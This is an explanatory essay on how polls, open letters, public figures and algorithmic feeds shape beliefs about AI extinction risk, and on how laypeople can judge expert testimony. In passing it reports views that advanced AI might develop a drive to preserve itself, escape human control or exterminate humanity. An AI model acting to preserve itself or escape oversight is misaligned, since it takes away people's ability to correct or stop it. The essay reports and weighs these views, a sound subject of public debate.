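# How public figures and algorithmic feeds shape public beliefs about AI risk

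## What do people believe about AI risk, and how do we know?

AI risk covers any serious harm that people expect from artificial intelligence (AI), from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. Specialists disagree sharply about the worst of these harms. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. People without training in the field cannot settle this disagreement themselves, because it depends on how machine-learning systems behave and on what systems that nobody has yet built will do. So almost everyone with a view on AI risk has taken it partly on trust, from a scientist, a politician, a podcast host or something they saw on their phone.

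First-hand experience helps people recognise some AI risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios in which a fictional chatbot goes wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that start earlier, in how a developer collects and uses data. Anyone can check whether a chatbot's citation is false, but there is no comparable way to check a claim about what AI will do to the labour market in ten years, let alone to humanity.

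### Kinds of risk and kinds of expertise

Li and colleagues adapt a definition of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. By that definition, a common scam and an unlikely extinction can both be serious risks, so two people who agree that AI is risky may still disagree about which harms are likely and how bad they would be.

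Some harms from AI have already happened. Researchers can count cases of deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), fraud and privacy breaches because these leave victims and records. Job loss is partly recorded and partly forecast. Other harms depend on how people decide to use the tools, such as to build weapons or extend surveillance. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control, has no past cases, so any estimate of it rests on argument. Researchers call their personal estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom.

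People who are very good at building AI systems may not have studied how those systems could fail catastrophically. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts with strong machine-learning skills had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, but people who already worry also have more reason to read the safety literature, and a single survey cannot show which explanation is right.

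Forecasting is a separate skill from technical expertise. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects figures from a tournament on long-run risks, in which AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) put it at 0.38%. Although the experts know the technology better, the superforecasters have better forecasting records. Neither group's accuracy has been tested on human extinction.

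Deciding what a government should do requires yet another kind of knowledge. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "Nobody has a crystal ball", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that researchers disagree about the scenarios, and that public policy should invest in understanding them better while avoiding the catastrophic ones. People can accept that argument without knowing whose p(doom) is right. A researcher with a well-founded p(doom) may also not know which law would reduce the risk.

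### What a poll can measure

Pollsters measure at least four things when they ask about AI risk: the probability people state, how concerned they say they are, how high they rank the issue, and which policies they support. The answers can lead to quite different conclusions about what the public believes.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue, so about 2% did both.

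Support for regulating AI is much broader than fear that it will cause extinction. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April and found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI, while 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. So at least 30% wanted more regulation without reporting that concern. Other concerns may explain their support. Among those who were asked the relevant question, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs, compared with 18% about the end of the human race.

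A percentage is probably the hardest answer to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. A poll respondent who types "10" might be expressing that uncertainty, reporting a risk they find unacceptable, or just saying "not very likely".

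The way people enter their answers also affects the probabilities they give. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked around 570 Americans, over four small polls, how likely it was that very advanced AI "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Respondents typed a number, moved a slider, or clicked a button that showed a range. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that people with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities, even before they read any of the arguments being tested. The pollsters guess that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers look socially acceptable. Overall, the mean was 24% and the median 11%, so a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up.

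AI Impacts calls this poll "small and scrappy" and recruited its respondents through an online service, so the levels deserve little weight. The effect of the format is more useful. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suspected that people state a higher number than they believe, reasoning that the world would look different if ordinary Americans truly gave extinction a one-in-nine chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament with the superforecasters, found a far larger effect. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. When it asked the same people for odds and gave examples of rare events for comparison, their estimates were about a million times lower. In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the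 team, and that the effect probably mattered less for the tournament's experts, who mostly had a view already.

Question wording is also a concern in surveys of specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, often used different wordings for randomly assigned groups. Half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching an AI milestone by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which that chance would reach a given level.

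### What Americans have told pollsters

Five polls from 2025 and 2026 show how wording affects a headline figure. Two are the polls by The Argument and YouGov already described. The others are YouGov (2025), Yahoo/YouGov (2025), and an Economist/YouGov poll reported in YouGov (2026).

| Dates | US sample | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 Aug 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which of these are "the most likely to cause human extinction"? Pick up to three | 16% picked robots or AI; 55% picked nuclear war | YouGov |
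| 23–27 Oct 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is this prediction to come true at some point: "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely | Yahoo/YouGov |
| 31 Mar–2 Apr 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 45% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | Adults | If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die: agree or disagree? | 22% agree, 50% disagree | YouGov |
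| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | The Argument |

Opinion probably did not fall from 53% to 22% in seven months. The questions differ too much to compare. The Yahoo/YouGov results show no "not sure" answers, whereas 18% of respondents gave that answer to YouGov's question about concern the following spring. The Yahoo question also asked about "at some point in the future," which is easier to agree with than a specific date. Most importantly, majorities rated each of the five predictions on the list as likely, including the optimistic ones. For example, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have said both. Respondents seem to have been judging whether each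 statement sounded plausible on its own more than making forecasts.

The 22% figure comes from a YouGov question about a statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings, though YouGov did not tell respondents that it was his. According to the statement, extinction is certain if anyone builds the AI it describes, so a person could think extinction fairly likely and still disagree.

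Few people name AI when asked to come up with threats to humanity's survival themselves. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a survey in which about 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents did so. But concern barely drops when a pollster asks about human extinction without mentioning AI. In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. Some of them surely had AI in mind, but these polls may partly reflect unease about technology in general.

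Tracking changes in belief requires asking the same question repeatedly, and YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closest to this. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults on 20 November that year. MarketingProfs reported 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% among 1,112 adult citizens in late June. In spring 2026, after three years of warnings, reassurances and new products, the figure was 45%, one point below the first reading. The dip in the middle is probably more than sampling noise, but the responses don't show what caused it. All these readings predate the viral resignation post of September 2026.

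Worry about nearer-term harms has risen more clearly. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who expect AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who said AI would mean fewer jobs, rather than more jobs or not much difference, rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

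YouGov samples from a panel of volunteers and weights its samples to match the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, which is generally a sounder basis for national estimates. In its June and July wave of 1,320 US adults, 39% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, and 68% said government had done too little to regulate it. Democrats said this more often than Republicans. Most respondents expected AI to harm privacy (69%) and jobs (58%), but in February and March, 57% had expected it to be good for medical research.

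Two smaller things can mislead a reader of these polls: who bears the risk and when people answered. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults from October 2025, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that most participants in a study of 402 US residents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article came out in March 2026, but the researchers had collected the answers in June 2023.

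Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on AI opinion is rare even in the United States. Evidence from other countries is thinner. In 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to collect UK residents' worries in their own words, which included fraud, deepfakes, greed and war. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares a survey of the German-speaking public with one of academic AI experts, using separate questions about risk to oneself and risk to society. Like the Dutch figure, these results each come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether opinion has changed.

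### Two channels of influence

If people take their views of AI partly on trust, it matters whom they hear and how the message reaches them. One channel is public figures, who can endorse a claim or demand. An endorsement is a public act of support, such as a signature, a post, an interview or a book blurb. Famous people can endorse reassurances as well as warnings. The other channel is the algorithmic feed, a stream of posts that software chooses and orders for each user. The channels overlap, since many people see public figures in clips that the software picked for them.

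Polls are a poor guide to how much public figures or algorithmic feeds shape beliefs about AI risk. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, and 43% answered "a great deal" or "a lot". The question measures the amount of exposure, but not whether it came from a newspaper, a colleague or a video app.

Even a perfect record of what people saw would not show what changed their minds. In the late-2024 poll that MarketingProfs reported, 36% of all respondents were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Neither survey shows what caused these differences. Worried people may look for news about AI, and a feed that learns from their clicks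 will then show them more of it. People who dislike AI may simply not use it. Age or occupation could affect both what people see and what they think. To isolate the effect of a message, a researcher has to randomly assign who sees it, then ask both groups the same question.

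## Which public figures have spoken about AI risk?

Some public figures were warning about AI years before most people had used a chatbot, while others were telling the public not to worry. These figures include domain experts (people whose work bears directly on the claim), company insiders, politicians, religious leaders, entertainers and business figures. Some endorsed a single sentence about priorities, while others endorsed a halt to a whole line of research, so the wording of each statement matters as much as who endorsed it.

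### Early warnings, 2014–15

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He also said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that AI needed some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level, according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by CSER, a Cambridge research centre.

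The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the new software he used to communicate. He feared that an AI would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. The same article quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed that humans would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". But he also said that nobody could know what would happen once a machine exceeded human intelligence.

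Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates discussed AI risk in January 2015 during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence*. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be positive if people managed it well, and to become a concern a few decades later. Crowe (2015) wrote in *Bill Gates* that Gates did not expect trouble in the near future.

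Headlines grouped the three men together, although Hawking had described how humans might lose out, Gates had given a rough timetable, and only Musk had suggested that governments act.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the first mass appeal of the chatbot era, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signers wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs did not stop quickly.

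The letter cited propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, so someone worried about only one of these had a reason to sign. The domain experts who signed included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. A few researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind also signed, as did Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang. None of the major AI companies paused. Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to O'Brien (2025) in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*.

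For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers of the open letter calling for a six-month AI pause to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope that the pause would happen, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, signed even though he thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous respondent also signed without reading the whole letter.

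They signed anyway, some hoping to give companies a justification for being cautious, some to get regulators to act, and others to reach the public. Their worries included manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. The study covered 37 volunteers, most of them among the letter's earliest signers, so it cannot show what share of all signers held any of these views. It does show that a signature can be poor evidence of what the signer believes.

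The May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was much shorter and asked for less. Signers agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no policy, deadline or probability, so someone who thought extinction unlikely could sign in good conscience as long as they thought the risk worth reducing.

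That probably helps explain how the statement drew in people who were building the technology, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, headed the list with Bengio. Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben appeared further down. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun did not sign. An open letter lists only people who agree, so even a very long one doesn't show how many experts would refuse to sign.

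### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made another appeal on 22 October 2025, this time without a six-month limit. (Its press release now carries the date 27 March 2026.) Signers called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

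The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* uses a stricter definition, requiring AI to outperform all humans at "essentially all" such tasks. The organisers still wanted controllable AI tools for health, energy and education. Newspapers called the demand a ban, but Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

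The signers were a much more varied group than in 2023. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am, who has embraced AI in his own work. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The religious signers included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed too, and O'Brien described their inclusion as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Donald Trump's political movement while his White House was trying to loosen limits on AI.

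Several signers explained themselves in the press release, and their reasons vary a good deal.

| Signer | Role | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher | AI must be incapable of harming people, and the public needs a stronger say |
| Stuart Russell | AI researcher | Developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction |
| Mary Robinson | Former president of Ireland | Superintelligence threatens the foundations of "our common humanity" |
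| Jon Wolfsthal | Former US national security official | Nobody should release such a system until they know it cannot escape control |
| Johnnie Moore | Evangelical leader | Building it is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary |
| Stephen Fry | Actor | People could neither understand nor control it |
| Prince Harry | Duke of Sussex | AI should serve humanity and not replace it |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Actor | Most people don't want AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells advertising |

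Only Russell mentions extinction in these remarks. Gordon-Levitt mostly criticizes products that companies already sell, and his criticism would still apply if superintelligence were impossible.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people hold a view and know that others do too, which makes it easier to voice. The extinction statement of 2023 had used the same phrase. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, told O'Brien more bluntly that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. He had also written to the heads of all the major US developers, but did not expect them to sign.

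The institute released a poll of US adults alongside the statement. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who wanted developers never to build superhuman AI and 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. (The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he seems to have counted everybody outside the 5%, including anyone who was unsure. The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement, although it comes from a poll that the campaign published.

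Critics mostly objected to the statement's lack of detail. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others objected that it did not explain how to carry out a prohibition, which would be difficult. The statement also fails to name anyone to judge when there is enough consensus or buy-in to meet its two conditions. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who writes about AI, replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary from the time, similarly argues that common knowledge does not require a concrete policy. This is a fair defence of the statement as a signal, but it does not answer Ball's objection to the policy.

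Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, pointed out that experts disagreed about when, or whether, superintelligence would arrive. O'Brien suggested that worries about superintelligence may also feed hype, because the companies pursuing it sometimes exaggerate what their products can do.

The signature counts are not fully reliable. Nolan reported more than 1,000 at the launch, and the statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Another page on the Future of Life Institute's site gives 134,015. Counts for the pause letter also differ. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, while Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 that spring.

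Organisations including the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers have also backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. A union can support that to protect its members' jobs, regardless of its views on extinction.

### Praise for a book about extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a month before the October 2025 statement. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their publisher promoted the book with praise from Fry, the actor Mark Ruffalo and the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke.

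A blurb commits a person to less than a signature does, since people can recommend a book without accepting its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in his blurb that he was sceptical that the current path would lead to human extinction. He allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination, and he thought the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration. Someone who saw only his name on the cover would probably have assumed that he agreed with the book's conclusion.

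### Figures who reassure or object

Those who reject extinction warnings also disagree with one another. LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero. Others accept that AI is dangerous but think the warnings focus on the wrong danger or do harm.

Mark Cuban, a technology billionaire and former investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, said on 15 September 2026 that he saw "far greater risk" in how people react to social media posts than in swarms of AI agents (TechSpot, *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat*, 2026). He thought social media algorithms were amplifying hostility to AI far more than positive sentiment. He found it ironic that Meta and Google would earn money from that hostility while spending heavily on AI. He was not calling for AI development to stop, and did not think it could.

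Cuban claimed that algorithmic feeds favour hostile posts about AI and that the human reaction is more dangerous than the AI agents. Researchers can check the first claim by comparing what people post with what the feeds show. Checking the second requires estimates of both dangers, which even perfect data about the feeds would not provide.

He posted during an unusually heated month. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had gone viral, and Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development, which Altman and Musk supported. President Trump called fears of an AI apocalypse a "hoax". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, praised Trump on stage for seeing "through all of that" and said "we're all just really grateful". Nvidia sells the chips AI companies depend on, so Huang has an obvious interest in rapid development. But Amodei, Altman and Musk run AI companies too, so a financial stake does not by itself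 distinguish those who warn about AI from those who reassure the public.

Members of Trump's administration had taken the same side a year earlier. Transformer reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismissed the "existential risk" of AI shortly before the October 2025 statement. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who then led White House AI policy, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about AI's risks.

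The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made the sceptical case at greater length. He questioned AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in September 2026 Alexander challenged him to defend his position in a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In the letter's subtitle, he grants that the dangers of AI are real but warns that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

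Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Neither man is an AI researcher by training, though Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity.

### Sceptics and believers on one list

On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading, Pinker's name appeared on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement about AI danger aimed at the company. Its signers object that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using a reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.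 They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, also led this one. The statement's charges, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, include that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers six days after publication. The signers included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for his work on cause and effect, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Pearl is an expert on AI, but Hart is an economist, and a Fields Medal does not qualify someone to judge a company's safety practices.

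Amodei, McKibben, the law professor Laurence Tribe and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, all signed the extinction statement in 2023. McKibben, Tribe and Babuschkin later signed the text attacking Amodei's company, Anthropic. The two texts make different claims, so they could sign both without changing their minds about extinction.

The new list of signatories was broader than the old one because people could agree about Anthropic for opposite reasons. It includes Soares, who thinks building superintelligence would kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

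In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) attacks the forecast in *AI 2027* and cites Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will extinguish humanity. Pinker had signed the same statement about Anthropic as Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%.

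## When is an endorsement evidence that a danger is real?

Pinker and Yampolskiy may agree about Anthropic, but at least one of them is badly wrong about extinction. Readers who don't know the subject face what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, which is how to decide which of two apparent experts to believe. Plato raised the problem, and in 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig answered that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. Alvin Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that this trust can rest on reasons. He listed five things a layperson can look at: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their past record.

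### Goldman's tests, applied to AI

A listener who can check an expert's premises and see that the conclusion follows doesn't need to consider who the expert is. But the premises are usually what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. The listener can still compare how experts handle objections. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. That lends some support to Pinker's refusal to debate Alexander. Their open letters are easier to assess, since a reader can read them slowly and see which objections each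 man left unanswered.

The number of experts who seem to endorse a danger depends on the question they are asked. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of the 111 respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A campaigner on either side could quote this survey accurately. The experts also disagreed about the premises of the extinction argument. While 51% thought that sufficiently advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, 35% thought that people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off.

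Credentials don't distinguish the camps either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and LeCun disagrees with the other two about extinction risk. Goldman treats a credential as a record that established experts judged that someone had mastered their field. The Turing Award is excellent evidence that all three understand neural networks, but no established profession certifies people to predict what an AI far more capable than humans would do.

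To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. If only one of two experts has a stake in the answer, a layperson has good reason to prefer the other. In AI, both companies and safety researchers have a stake, since companies want customers and investors, and safety researchers depend on grants for work that would matter much less if the danger were small. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole field, because then every expert a layperson might consult has them.

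Goldman thinks track records may be the best test. Few people can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Predictions of extinction can't be checked this way, so the nearest substitute is to check what people predicted about AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* does this for 38 questions from 2022 whose answers are now known. Both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI then made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. For AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

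This seems to favor the experts, who were also more worried about extinction, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons. The people who forecast best held no distinctive view on long-run risks. The groups' expectations about AI's abilities have since moved closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The gap over extinction can therefore no longer be explained by superforecasters expecting slow progress.

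Levy doubts that any of these tests can do what Goldman wants. To judge whether experts agree for good reasons, whether funding has corrupted them or whether a past success is relevant, a layperson would need much of the expertise they lack. He thinks people can use the tests only to extend trust they already have. Whether someone takes Hinton's career as a reason to listen to him, for example, will depend on whether they trust universities. Levy's argument seems right about disputes between researchers with equally good credentials, which is where a layperson most wants help. It is less convincing about fame, because a layperson can tell that an actor has never trained a neural network without understanding how one works.

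### Judging outside one's field

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers ran trials and concluded that the doses did neither. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud, and vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign. He is the main example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) of an "epistemic trespasser", someone who is competent in one field and passes judgement in another where they are not. According to Ballantyne, an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence and the skill to interpret it, and a trespasser lacks at least one.

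The term "epistemic trespassing" may not cover actors and princes. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, apply it to untrained novices as well as to experts who stray outside their field. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, reserves it for experts, because he is concerned with listeners who correctly recognise an expert and then trust that person on the wrong subject. Given that concern, Hawking is a more troubling case than Stephen Fry, because few people suppose that acting teaches anyone about superintelligence, but it is easy to suppose that theoretical physics does. A Fields Medal could mislead listeners in the same way.

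AI researchers can also trespass outside their expertise. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Whether AI could cause human extinction is surely a hybridized question, since it draws on at least machine learning, computer security, economics and politics. In the survey of 111 experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers knew the idea better but were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning.

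Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing on another field: the other field has no relevant evidence, one's own field has already settled the matter, or one's skills carry over. A machine-learning engineer who dismisses the safety literature is relying on the first. Ballantyne accepts that excuse for ignoring astrologers, but notes that it usually takes work to learn that a field is worthless. Physicists and psychologists who judge AI are more likely to rely on their general ability to reason. The evidence on whether that ability carries over is discouraging. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, people who had solved a puzzle set in medicine or in warfare failed to solve it in the other setting because they did not see that the two versions had the same structure.

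He recommends that trespassers lower their confidence, or investigate a question without giving a verdict. They can also make conditional claims, such as "if the engineers are right about this, the government should do that". Jack Shanahan's sceptical blurb for Yudkowsky and Soares's book came close to this. A bare disclaimer may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a courtroom expert who strays outside their field is trespassing even if they say they are not speaking as an expert.

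Critics of Ballantyne ask who gets to draw the boundaries. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* describes "squatters", groups whose members promote one another as experts and use that status to shut out criticism. Either camp in the AI dispute could accuse the other of this. Some machine-learning researchers think people who write about extinction claim expertise without having built anything, while some safety researchers think the engineers claim expertise on a question they never studied. A layperson therefore cannot find out who the experts are by asking either group.

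Watson objects that Ballantyne is too suspicious of people who judge questions outside their own field. A blood specialist in charge of a patient can reasonably overrule a cancer specialist's plan, because the two share much of their training and the blood specialist knows the whole case. By the same reasoning, a former national security official can say something useful about how a hostile state might misuse AI, and an economist about lost jobs. Neither has much authority on whether training could give an AI a drive to survive. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that skills carry over between fields more often than most philosophers have recognised, but think outsiders nearly always lack the feel, which comes from long experience in a field, for whom to defer to and when to be careful about disagreeing.

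### How far one name should move the odds

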